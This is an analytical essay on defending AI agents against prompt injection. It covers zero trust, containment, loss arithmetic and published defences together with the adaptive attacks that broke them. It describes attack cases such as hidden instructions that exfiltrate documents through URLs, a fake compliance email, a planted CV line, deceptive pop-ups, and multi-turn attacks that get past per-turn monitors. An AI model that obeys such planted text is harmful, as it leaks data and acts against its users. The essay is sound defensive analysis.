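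Rose and colleagues compare older perimeter security to an airport, where passengers go through security once and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. In a zero trust network, designers put checkpoints as close as possible to each resource they want to protect. A policy engine decides each access request, an enforcement point opens or closes the connection, and permission to use one resource doesn't carry over to another.

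The guide combines the two goals. Under its definition, designers view the network as compromised, but the crux is still "the goal to prevent unauthorized access to data and services". These are compatible because designers give up on keeping attackers off the network and try to stop them at each file and service instead. This makes the policy engine an obvious target, and the guide lists subversion of the decision process first among its threats.

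Only part of this carries over to AI agents. Much of zero trust consists of checking identity, such as whether the right user is on the right device with up-to-date software. The firm's misled assistant would pass every such check because it really is the firm's assistant, working through the employee's real account. The limit on what each request can reach might still stop it.

### A deputy that anyone can confuse

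Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. In ordinary software, engineers can repair a confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that no such repair is available for a language model, which is an "inherently confusable deputy" because of the way it processes text. He advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product or appliance will remove, and to manage it in how they design, build and operate the system. He says both developers and risk owners need to understand this.

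When a model can call tools, he estimates the possible impact of prompt injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The firm should therefore imagine giving a stranger the employee's mailbox, the shared drive and the power to send messages in her name. If the firm couldn't tolerate that, telling the model to be careful isn't enough protection.

David C recommends that designers concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and not rely only on keeping malicious text away from the model. One such safeguard, which came out of an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. Once the firm's assistant opens the supposed auditor's email, it has only the rights of an unknown outsider.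 Outsiders can't open the shared drive, so the assistant can't fetch the payroll, however convincing the email is.

The rule is attractive because nobody has to decide whether an email is malicious, but for the same reason it blocks legitimate requests. Suppose a client emails to ask for a copy of her contract, and the employee tells the assistant to deal with it. The assistant loses access to the drive when it reads the email, so it can't attach the contract.

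David C still recommends some prevention, such as marking outside text as data to make attacks harder. But he warns developers against blocking lists of known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly, and against any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection. His most demanding advice is that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. This partly answers the complaint that survivability gives careless makers an excuse, because an owner who takes the advice seriously has to state how much risk is tolerable and must sometimes conclude that the product shouldn't exist. David C fears that many owners won't take it seriously, and that this could lead to a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused.

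The chip company NVIDIA has turned the older slogan into "Assume prompt injection". Its *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* separates the hijacking of a model from the impact that follows, much as the payroll example separates compromise from consequence.

NVIDIA gives the example of an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. Its database also includes posts from a public developer forum. An attacker hides instructions in a post, in characters that people don't see. When an employee later asks about the same topic, the software retrieves the post along with some internal documents. The model follows the hidden instructions and encodes the documents into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser contacts that address when it displays the answer, which sends the data to the attacker's server.

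The company could have screened the forum post before it reached the model, but it would be more dependable to strip web addresses out of the model's answers or have the browser refuse to contact unknown sites. Either remedy would contain the leak even if nobody recognised the hidden instructions, though those instructions could still manipulate the model into giving the employee a false answer.

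### The refund desk

OpenAI gave similar advice in March 2026, drawing on a comparison with human fraud. It had found that the most effective real attacks on its agents increasingly resembled social engineering, which means deceiving people into doing things. One attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, was a friendly email about restructuring materials. It referred to a meeting the previous week, listed some plausible tasks and said that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In tests where the user asked for deep research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

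A well-made attack message contains no suspicious phrase for a filter to detect. The filter would have to verify that the meeting mentioned in the message took place and that the compliance system exists, which it usually can't do. OpenAI concludes that spotting a well-made attack is as hard as spotting a lie.

Businesses already employ people who can be tricked into misusing their authority. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, or threaten her, and sometimes she will believe a false story. Her employer trains her and gives her rules but still expects her to be fooled sometimes, so the software she uses caps how much she can refund, whatever she believes. OpenAI recommends that companies ask what controls a human worker would have in the agent's place, and then build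 those.

An advantage of the cap is that the employer can state the most that any one deception will cost without knowing anything about how liars work. But OpenAI's comparison with human workers doesn't account for how much more alike copies of one model are. A story that fools one worker may not fool another, whereas one that fools a model is more likely to work on its copies. If the cap is £50 a customer and somebody has a script tell a successful story in 10,000 chats, the firm can lose £500,000. It therefore needs a second cap on the total, but once an attacker has used that up, honest customers can't get refunds until someone resets it. Shared weaknesses also caused problems for intrusion tolerance when all the servers had the same flaw.

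OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person can, though such a model won't always be feasible or affordable. If OpenAI is right, a cap on the consequences of compromise will matter less often, but it will be just as useful when the model is fooled.

### Whether the comparison with scams misleads

OpenAI had made an earlier version of this comparison in a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser. In a sentence quoted by ITPro, the company likened prompt injection to "scams and social engineering on the web" and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, calls the comparison misleading. This criticism predates the refund example, so OpenAI's later version deserves separate consideration.

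The first objection to comparing prompt injection with scams is that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. This is correct, and it weakens any use of the comparison to suggest that prompt injection is unavoidable. Engineers might be able to redesign models in a way that nobody can redesign people, and the company that sells the model is best placed to try. But the difference matters little for the refund cap, which limits the loss in the same way whether a scam or a prompt injection caused it.

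Training reduces successful phishing and prompt injection attacks but eliminates neither. The Decoder contrasts the two, saying that users can learn to resist phishing, while OpenAI must find a technical fix for prompt injection. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI also trains its models against attacks, as the same article explains, and staff who have taken a phishing course still click on malicious links.

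The complaint about responsibility has more force. The Decoder argues that by equating the two problems OpenAI shifts responsibility onto its users, or at least implies that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. The advice that accompanied the December post gives this complaint some support. Users were advised to browse while logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to review their emails and do whatever is needed. Following this advice makes the agent safer, but also limits it to doing less than OpenAI advertised.

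The customer-service version instead gives the duty to the employer. The employer controls the till, so it caps refunds rather than relying on customers or the worker's judgement alone to prevent fraud. By that reasoning, whoever builds and deploys an agent should limit it. OpenAI follows this reasoning only partly. Its check on outgoing data either blocks a suspicious transfer or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. In the second case, the final safeguard is a busy person reading a dialogue box, so The Decoder's point about inattention applies again.

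The Decoder concludes that it is hard to justify using agents for banking or confidential documents until someone fixes the flaw. It reports that targeted attacks succeeded more than three times in ten against Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. David C's rule about intolerable risk leads to nearly the same conclusion, but he would first ask what the agent could do once fooled. An agent that can only read a bank balance may be as easy to fool as one that can empty the account, but it can do less harm.

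### What authority survives

The newsletter Controlled Agency argues that a common view of AI security leaves out containment. Many security professionals believe that nobody can really defend AI systems, and that the mature response is to accept breaches and get good at incident response. The writer, who used to break into systems professionally, once held this view too. Prevention succeeds when attacks don't happen, incident response when the organisation recovers quickly, and containment when an attacker who has already got in can accomplish very little.

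Controlled Agency proposes that designers assume the manipulation succeeds and ask "what authority survives the compromise?" In the older kind of attack, an intruder ran malicious code, which defenders could find and quarantine. A manipulated agent takes steps that are each within its rights but benefit someone else, so there is no foreign code to remove. The owner can control which rights the agent has and whether they can be revoked mid-session.

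The essay's evidence against relying on response is a test of attacks that build up over several turns of conversation. Monitoring that judged each request separately caught none of them before the decisive turn. Controlled Agency doesn't give the number of trials, but the number hardly matters, because every turn was harmless on its own and a monitor that looked at single turns had nothing to find. A monitor that follows the whole conversation might do better, but the result doesn't show whether it would.

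The better argument is that responders need time between a compromise and its consequences. When the firm's assistant can mail any file to anyone, the payroll may be lost less than a second after the model decides to send it, too fast for even an alert team to prevent. If the mail tool holds every attachment to a new address for an hour, the team has that hour to stop it. For this reason, Controlled Agency claims that containment makes incident response possible at all. That is an overstatement, since a late response can still limit how the stolen data is misused.

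### Whether containment is only prevention renamed

The objection that Controlled Agency raises to its own thesis is that containment is only prevention aimed at the harm, and that a determined attacker will get through that barrier too by chaining together whatever permissions the agent still has.

The description is fair, since a monitor that refuses to send the payroll does prevent something. The best reply is that what it prevents is easier to define and to check. A rule about where attachments may go, like the one that supporters of elimination propose, concerns an event in an ordinary program. Software can test for that event every time, and people can agree afterwards on whether it happened. Whether an email manipulated the model is harder to check because it depends on why the model produced an output. The same request to the mail tool could come from the employee's real instruction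 or from a planted line, and the request doesn't show which. An attacker can also write a misleading email in endless ways, but the file can leave through only a few tools.

Anyone who gives this reply concedes much to the case for elimination, because the barrier still has to meet Anderson's requirements even if it is called "containment". In AI, keeping consequences survivable often means giving up on eliminating compromise in the model while demanding something close to elimination in the software around it.

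The reply also covers only events that someone thought to forbid. Suppose the firm blocks confidential attachments to unknown addresses. The rule doesn't stop an attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox, because that address is known. If the confidential label applies to the file and not to its contents, the assistant can also copy the salaries into the body of a message without breaking the rule. A commenter on the Controlled Agency essay suspects that most teams fail earlier, by connecting an agent to tools and data without defining its authority.

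Some harmful actions look like ordinary ones. OpenAI's test agent emailed the user's resignation to the chief executive, and a rule against writing to the chief executive would be absurd. The email was harmful because the user hadn't wanted it sent. To detect that, the software must either ask her or judge whether something has misled the model. In such cases, checking the later event no longer has an advantage.

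The objection succeeds against the view that containment is a wholly new kind of defence, but not against survivability, which also includes a plan for when the barrier fails. Two firms might install the same monitor in front of the payroll and look identical in normal operation. One assumes that the monitor is enough. The other assumes that it will fail some day, so it keeps former employees' records where the AI assistant can't reach them, stores a log on a separate machine and knows whom to warn.

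Controlled Agency leaves open a second and possibly harder question, which is what to do if an agent's authority can't be reduced without making it useless. An assistant that handles all of an executive's correspondence, for example, needs to read everything and write to anyone. David C would advise against using a language model there if the risk is intolerable. OpenAI would advise looking at how firms control people with similar powers. Firms give finance directors very broad authority, but they usually require a second signature on large payments. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same thing for computers in 1975 and called it "separation of privilege". They reasoned that if a lock needs two keys held by different people, no single deception can open it. For an agent, the second approval has to come from someone who hasn't relied on the same misleading email as the agent. That will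 often mean a person, and each request takes up some of the time that the firm bought the agent to save.

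## What each goal buys: a model of likelihood and loss

Every safeguard has a drawback, such as the time a second approval takes, so a firm needs some idea of what it gets in return. A defence can make compromises rarer or reduce the loss from each one. Simple arithmetic shows how these effects combine and when one is worth more than the other.

### How often an attack gets through

Suppose an attacker makes *n* attempts to mislead the firm's assistant. Each succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects any other. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one compromise is

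1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance is about 63%. If better training cuts *p* to 0.1%, it drops to about 10%. But an attacker who then sends 1,000 emails instead of 100 raises it back to about 63%.

When *p* is small, the chance of any compromise depends almost entirely on *np*, the average number of successful attacks, so an attacker can cancel a tenfold reduction in *p* by trying ten times as often. To keep that chance below 1% against a million attempts, the firm would need *p* to be about one in a hundred million, and confirming so low a rate would take hundreds of millions of tests. The number of attempts stops mattering only if *p* is exactly zero, as it is for SQL injection against a parameterised query.

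### Adding the loss

An uncontained compromise costs the firm *L*. A contained one costs a smaller amount, *B*, perhaps for the staff time it takes to investigate an alert and clean out the assistant's memory. Containment fails with probability *q*, and then the firm loses *L* after all. The average cost of a compromise is therefore *qL* + (1 − *q*)*B*, and the expected loss over all the attempts is

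*np*(*qL* + (1 − *q*)*B*).

In an illustrative case, *np* = 1, *L* = $1,000,000, *B* = $5,000 and *q* = 1%. A firm with no containment has *q* = 1, so every compromise costs the full $1,000,000.

| Defences | Expected compromises | Average cost of each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tenfold better prevention | 0.1 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Containment | 1 | $14,950 | $14,950 |
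| Both | 0.1 | $14,950 | $1,495 |

Prevention divides the loss by 10, containment divides it by about 67, and together they divide it by about 670. The factors multiply because prevention reduces the number of compromises and containment reduces the loss from each. The firm loses the million only if the model is misled and the barrier also fails.

In dollars, though, each defence makes the other less valuable. Tenfold better prevention saves $900,000 without containment, but only $13,455 with it. A finance director who has paid for containment could reasonably refuse to spend another $50,000 on prevention, even though that would remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

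Containment beats prevention here only because of the values chosen. Prevention that divides *p* by *k* does better whenever 1/*k* is less than *q* + (1 − *q*)*B*/*L*, which with these values means *k* above about 67. A hundredfold cut in *p*, for example, would leave an expected loss of $10,000. Even a tenfold cut, which leaves $100,000, does better than containment if the barrier fails one time in five, because containment then leaves $204,000. The same is true if the clean-up cost *B* rises to $100,000, which raises the expected loss under containment to $109,000.

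Engineers can also use the formula to decide what to work on next. Of the $14,950, $10,000 comes from the one case in a hundred in which the barrier fails, so they should reduce *q* first. Once *q* is down to 0.1%, most of the loss comes from *B*. Even with a perfect barrier, the expected loss is still $5,000 as long as attackers keep misleading the model.

### Rarer losses or smaller ones

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished "self-protection", which makes a loss less likely, from "self-insurance", which makes it smaller. *Secure or Insure* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) applies these terms to computers. For example, a firewall is self-protection and regular backups are self-insurance.

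Preventing prompt injection is self-protection because it lowers the chance that the model is misled. If the unwelcome event is a misled model, containment is self-insurance because it limits the resulting loss. If the event is the loss of the payroll, containment is self-protection because it makes that loss less likely.

*The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) develops the theory for health insurance, but two of its results also apply here. One is that, for a given amount of ordinary insurance, self-protection and self-insurance are substitutes, so people who buy more of one will want less of the other. The finance director's refusal is an example.

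The other result is that self-insurance reduces the variation in outcomes more than self-protection does, even when both reduce the expected loss equally. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of losing $1,000,000. Halving either the chance or the loss cuts its expected loss from $100,000 to $50,000. Halving the chance lowers the standard deviation from $300,000 to about $218,000, while halving the loss lowers it to $150,000. If the firm has $600,000 in reserve, it can survive the halved loss, but halving the chance still leaves a 5% chance of bankruptcy. A cautious owner should therefore prefer to halve the loss if both options cost the same.

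The two goals may not cost the same. As Grossklags and colleagues explain, Ehrlich and Becker assumed that the cost of self-insurance doesn't depend on how likely the loss is. A backup costs the same whether the disk fails every year or once a century. Likewise, the firm has to build and maintain its monitor even if nobody ever attacks, so containment becomes worse value as *p* falls.

### How much prevention is worth buying

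Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, bring in the cost of defence. In their model, a firm spends *z* to reduce the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S*(*z*). If *D* is the loss at stake, allowing for the chance that nobody attacks, the net benefit is

(*v* − *S*(*z*))*D* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. That point depends on how quickly *S* falls. Gordon and Loeb tried two families of curves, *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β* and *v*^(*αz* + 1), in which *α* and *β* measure how effective the spending is. In both families, the firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect with no new spending.

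In one of their examples, a firm expects to lose $400,000 to a breach if it spends nothing on prevention. Spending $100,000 would halve the chance of a breach, $200,000 would cut it to a third of its original level, and $300,000 would cut it to a quarter. The firm does best to spend $100,000, because a second $100,000 would reduce the remaining $200,000 expected loss by only about $67,000. If containment had already cut the $400,000 expected loss to $100,000, the firm would do best to spend nothing on prevention, even if spending reduced the chance of a breach just as much.

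Under the second family of curves, with the same $400,000 at stake, prevention is worth buying only if an attack's initial chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little risk to remove, and above it the information is so exposed that each dollar reduces the risk too little. If prompt injection follows a curve like this, a firm with an easily misled assistant should spend its money on something other than making the assistant harder to mislead. But nobody has shown that prompt injection does follow such a curve, and Gordon and Loeb chose their curves mainly for their simple form.

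Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit requires that the firm care only about its average loss, that new defences have no fixed cost, and that the loss not be catastrophic. They also assume that no finite amount of spending can make vulnerable information perfectly secure, so their model excludes the goal of eliminating compromise from the start.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, began with threats that a firm can remove completely at a price *b*, using the curve *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*. On some of these curves, the firm should spend close to half of its expected loss. Changing the curves slightly so that the risk never reaches zero makes them meet Gordon and Loeb's conditions and gives the same result, so 37% is not a general limit. If one also drops a technical smoothness requirement, the best amount to spend can approach the whole expected loss.

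*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites later proofs that the 37% limit holds whenever *S* is "log-convex", meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A defence that eliminates a threat at a finite price can't meet this condition, because the last dollars remove all the remaining risk. The limit may suit filters and training, which tend to become harder to improve, but not a change of design. If a firm expects to lose $400,000 to SQL injection and can remove the flaw for $300,000, it should pay, even though that is 75% of the expected loss. Fixing only half of the vulnerable queries might achieve very little, since an attacker needs only one that the developers missed.

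### An attack that works everywhere

The model so far assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of a language model share weaknesses, and an attacker can look for one in private. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same assistant, and an attacker tests 1,000 emails on a private copy. If each email has a 0.1% chance of working, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. If that email then works on every firm, the attacker compromises an average of 632 firms, compared with an average of one if each firm had been sent a different, untested email. A firm that counts only the attempts in its own mail log will therefore badly underestimate *n*.

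Shared flaws matter even if they don't change the average loss. Suppose each of the 1,000 firms has a 0.1% chance of an uncontained compromise. If the compromises are independent, there is less than a one in a thousand chance that more than five firms suffer one. If they all depend on the same flaw, nothing happens 99.9% of the time, and otherwise all 1,000 firms lose a million dollars each at once. Each firm faces the same risk in both cases, but an insurer that covers all of them could easily survive the first and might not survive the second.

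Multiplying the two defences' separate failure rates can also understate the risk, because both may fail on the same attacks. *q* is the chance that containment fails after an attacker has misled the model. Suppose the barrier is a second language model that reads the same email, and that it stops 99% of attacks when engineers test it separately. The emails that mislead the first model may also mislead the second. If half of them do, *q* is 50% rather than 1%, and the expected loss is $502,500 instead of $14,950. A monitor that checks only the file and the address is less vulnerable to this because it never reads the attacker's argument.

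### Attackers who respond

Managers tend to treat security like any other investment. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, object that hackers adapt their strategy to what a firm does, and recommend game theory instead. The same objection applies to the formula, which treats *n* as fixed even though attackers choose it.

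Attackers may give up if attacks stop being profitable. Suppose a successful attack is worth $10,000 to a criminal and each attempt costs 50 cents. If *p* is 1% and the firm has no containment, an attempt brings in $100 on average. Tenfold better prevention reduces this to $10, and containment that fails 1% of the time reduces it to $1, so the attack is still profitable with either defence alone. With both, an attempt brings in 10 cents, which is less than it costs, and a rational criminal stops. *n* then falls to zero, so the two defences together do better than the formula predicts. Low returns won't deter a spy or a vandal who isn't seeking profit.

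Protecting one target can also increase the danger to others if attackers switch to more vulnerable ones, as Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002) point out about terrorism in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*. Grossklags and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which the attacker always picks the least protected computer. Each owner then wants their computer to be slightly better protected than the least protected one, and together they nearly always put more effort into protection than would be best for the group.

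### Depending on other people's defences

Prevention can also fail because of someone else's neglect. Grossklags and colleagues compare several games in which each player decides how much to spend on protection and how much on self-insurance. A player's self-insurance works whatever the other players do, but the benefit of protection depends on everyone's choices.

In the "weakest-link" game, everyone is only as well protected as the least protected player, much as one weak password can let an intruder into a whole organisation. Suppose each player expects to lose $1,000 without protection, full protection costs $200 and full self-insurance costs $400. Everyone would do best if all players bought full protection. But if one player buys only half as much, the others gain nothing by buying more than that. Matching that level costs each player $600 ($100 for protection and $500 in expected losses),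 so self-insurance is cheaper. At these prices, players prefer self-insurance whenever the lowest level of protection is below 75%.

This outcome is likely in large groups. If each of 100 firms has a 1% chance of buying no protection, the chance that at least one buys none is 63%, by the same formula as for repeated attacks. Every firm can therefore rationally choose survivability even if prevention would cost each of them half as much. So the fact that many firms prefer containment is weak evidence that elimination is the wrong goal.

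In the "best-shot" game, one well-protected player is enough to keep everyone safe. The group would usually do best if one player bought full protection and the others bought none, but without coordination, each has a reason to leave the expense to someone else. The developer of a widely used library or language model is in a similar position. This supports CISA's view that makers should remove flaws at the source, and suggests that many won't do so without outside pressure or reward.

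These games make self-insurance look better than it often is because they assume that a fully self-insured player loses nothing, which amounts to setting both *B* and *q* to zero. A backup may come close to this when a file is deleted, but it doesn't reduce the harm when a file is stolen.

### Losses with no typical size

*L* has been a single number so far, but losses from computer crime can vary enormously. Suppose 99% of uncontained compromises cost $100,000 and the other 1% cost $90 million. The average is still about a million dollars. But a firm that has had ten has a 90% chance of having seen only the cheaper kind, and it will probably conclude that *L* is a tenth of its true value. Some heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore, have no finite average, so the formula gives no usable answer.

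Prevention makes losses of every size rarer by the same proportion. A limit on what the agent can reach may instead set a maximum loss, as a refund cap does, and a firm can rely on that maximum without estimating the average loss. But if the limit has a flaw, the $90 million loss is possible again.

### Anticipation and resilience

Unforeseen attacks are harder still to include in a calculation. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky considered the same difficulty for technological risks in general. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. For example, banning certain medicines is anticipation, while an innovative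 medical industry provides resilience.

Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, attributes this preference to the uncertainty and complexity of modern societies and to competitive markets' ability to learn by trial and error. For example, suppose half of the successful attacks on the firm come by routes nobody has foreseen. If engineers close every other route, the expected loss is still $500,000. A barrier around the payroll reduces it to $14,950, whichever route the attacker takes to the model.

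The same reasoning suggests that anticipation is the better strategy when people can foresee a danger and already know a good remedy, because further accidents would teach them little. SQL injection met both conditions for years while breaches continued. Anticipation is also better when a single error would be too large to recover from, since people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

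His distinction doesn't exactly match the two goals in AI security. Containment is partly a form of anticipation, because designers set its limits in advance, and it can fail in ways they didn't foresee. Resilience also requires staff, money and time that the firm hasn't already committed to a predicted danger. And an attacker, unlike a dangerous medicine, studies the defenders and learns by trial and error as they do.

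### Four quantities

Two engineers can agree on this arithmetic and still want different defences, because they estimate *p*, *B* and *q* differently or disagree about whether the firm could bear *L*.

If developers can bring *p* to zero for a language model, or reduce it faster than attackers can increase *n*, containment around the model adds little. David C doubts developers can do either. If *p* stays well above zero, much depends on whether the agent can still do its job under limits that keep *B* and *q* small. An assistant that only summarises mail probably can, but one that handles all of an executive's correspondence may not be able to.

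Expected loss is a sensible guide for someone who can absorb the loss and carry on, which is why Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses. Cook and Graham say that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that the market values appropriately, and that irreplaceable goods need a separate theory. If the firm couldn't bear *L* even once, it should look at the chance of that loss ever happening in *n* attempts, which is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. To keep that chance below 1% over 10,000 attempts, *pq* has to be about one in a million, for instance with *p* and *q* both at 0.1%. A firm that can't achieve this should keep the payroll somewhere the assistant can't reach.

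## Whether a language model can be made impossible to manipulate

If no text could mislead the firm's assistant, *p* would be zero, as it is for SQL injection against a parameterised query. David C suspects that *p* can never be brought to zero for prompt injection, because of how language models produce text.

### Only the next token

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and its layers combine these numbers so that earlier tokens influence what the model makes of later ones. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the tokens so far are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the model computes

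P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

This formula includes the text but not who wrote it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in her CV telling the model to approve her. The developer thinks of the request as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model receives both as tokens and predicts what is likely to follow.

In older software, the hardware can keep instructions and data apart. Some ARM processors, for example, tag memory by purpose and enforce the tags. David C regards the usual defences for language models, such as marking outside text as data, as attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it.

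His argument is a good description of current models, but it doesn't show that every possible model must lack the boundary. "Predicting the next token" describes a model's output and doesn't restrict its input. A designer could attach a label *l* to each token, saying whether it came from the developer, the user or a stranger, and have the model compute

P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | (*x*₁, *l*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *l*ₙ)).

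This model would still only predict the next token, but it would know the source of everything it read.

### Building the boundary into the model

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure how well a model separates the instructions it is given from the data it is asked to process. The test places a small extra task either in the instructions or in the data. A model that separates the two perfectly does the task in the first case and ignores it in the second. None of the models tested came close, and rewording the prompt or retraining the model either helped little or made it less useful.

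One remedy is to reserve special markers for the boundary between instructions and data. In StruQ, a defence by Chen and colleagues (2024), software puts these markers around the data and deletes any that an outsider has typed. Developers train the model to ignore instructions between the markers. *ASIDE* (2025), by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, changes the model's first step by rotating the list of numbers that represents each data token by 90 degrees. The same word therefore has a different internal form in an email than in the user's request. The resulting models were much better at separating instructions from data and did better on standard prompt injection tests, with no loss of usefulness.

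But these designs guarantee only part of what a parameterised query does. Software can ensure that the label is correct and that no outsider can forge it, but what the model does with the label still depends on training. A database cannot run a parameter's value as a command, whereas the rotated tokens pass through the same layers as all the others and influence every later prediction. The firm could therefore be certain that the model had received the email as untrusted text and still not know how the model would treat it.

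An assistant can't summarise an email without being influenced by it, so designers can't block all such influence. They have to allow some kinds and exclude others, and the difference is hard to define. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice in her inbox. The invoice is supposed to determine who gets the money and how much. A forged invoice does the same without containing any instructions, so a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still pay it.

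This is a stronger reason for doubt than the one about next-token prediction. A better architecture might someday stop models from obeying strangers. That would be a great improvement, but strangers could still lie to them.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

The defences that researchers had published by late 2025 did badly against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of them. Some reword the prompt, some retrain the model, and others add a filter or a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

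Those rates came mainly from fixed lists of old attacks, or from automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used attackers who propose some attacks, score how well each one works, keep the best and use them to propose better ones. They ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients:** the attacker uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help.
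- **Reinforcement learning:** a second language model writes attacks, and training rewards it for those that work.
- **Search:** a program evolves a population of attacks, with a language model suggesting the mutations.
- **People:** more than 500 participants in an online competition try to break the defence by hand.

How well a defence called Spotlighting performs depends heavily on the attacker. Spotlighting marks the trusted part of the prompt with special delimiters and tells the model to pay particular attention to it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents with tools, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks.

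Another defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. The success rate of attacks against it also rose from very low to above 95%. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a step that the user's task required, so repeating the request did not expose it.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and none of the 12 was robust. One of them was StruQ, which uses reserved markers.

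These figures don't predict how a firm's defences would hold up against its everyday email. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to break each defence, allowed it plenty of computing power, and in some cases gave it access to the model's internals. They tested whether each defence could be broken, but didn't measure how much effort that took. They also tested each defence alone, whereas a firm would probably use several. The failure of these twelve defences doesn't prove that another would fail.

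The study does undermine the earlier evidence that these defences worked. The same thing had already happened in image recognition, where for about a decade defences against doctored images appeared at leading conferences and were then broken by variations on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues complain that people working on language models have overlooked that experience, and they hold that a defence isn't robust if it fails against any one of the four kinds of attacker.

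### Pop-ups that conceal their purpose

A year later, web agents had the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages by placing pop-ups over screenshots of ten real websites. Each pop-up looks like a routine sign-in notice, a check that the visitor is human or a request for permission. Its button leads to a malicious download, a fake sign-in page or a page that asks for access, but a screenshot doesn't show the destination.

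The attacker in this test knows how the defence works but not the model's weights, and gets up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up's wording and appearance. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's final action, such as typing into the fake sign-in page, before the defence raises an alarm. The average success rate was 91.87% across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% across eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

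Defences that inspect only a screenshot were at a disadvantage because they couldn't detect where the button led. But some defences in the second group could also read the page's text, and that group's average was no lower.

The pop-ups are more like the forged invoice than the hidden line in the CV, because they mislead the agent about where a button leads. They also include an instruction to click, but so do thousands of legitimate websites, and an agent that refused every such instruction couldn't browse. Labelling the page as untrusted wouldn't be enough for the agent to decide whether to click.

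### What the impossibility proofs assume

Experiments can show that particular defences fail, but a proof might rule out a whole approach. No proof could show that every language model can be manipulated, because a program that answers every message with the same refusal is a language model of a sort, and nobody can manipulate it. Impossibility proofs therefore have to assume something about what the model can do, how the defence works or how much text the attacker may write.

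Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. In a simplified version of their argument, the bad part starts with a small weight *α*. The attacker writes sentences that the bad part would be more likely to produce than the good part, by a factor of *e*^*β* each. After *n* sentences, the odds that the model will continue in the manner of the bad part are

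*α*/(1 − *α*) × *e*^(*βn*).

The odds become even when *n* = ln((1 − *α*)/*α*)/*β*. If *β* is 1 and *α* is one in a million, the attacker needs about 14 sentences. If better training makes the bad behaviour a million times rarer, cutting *α* to one in a trillion, the attacker needs about 28 sentences, only twice as many.

The result is alarming if its assumptions hold. One is that *α* is never zero, so the result doesn't apply to training that removes the bad part altogether. Another is that hostile text keeps shifting the odds at the same rate however much of it the model reads. That might not be true of a model that responds less to such text as it reads more of it, or that gives the text less weight because of its label. The result also shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not how hard it is to find.

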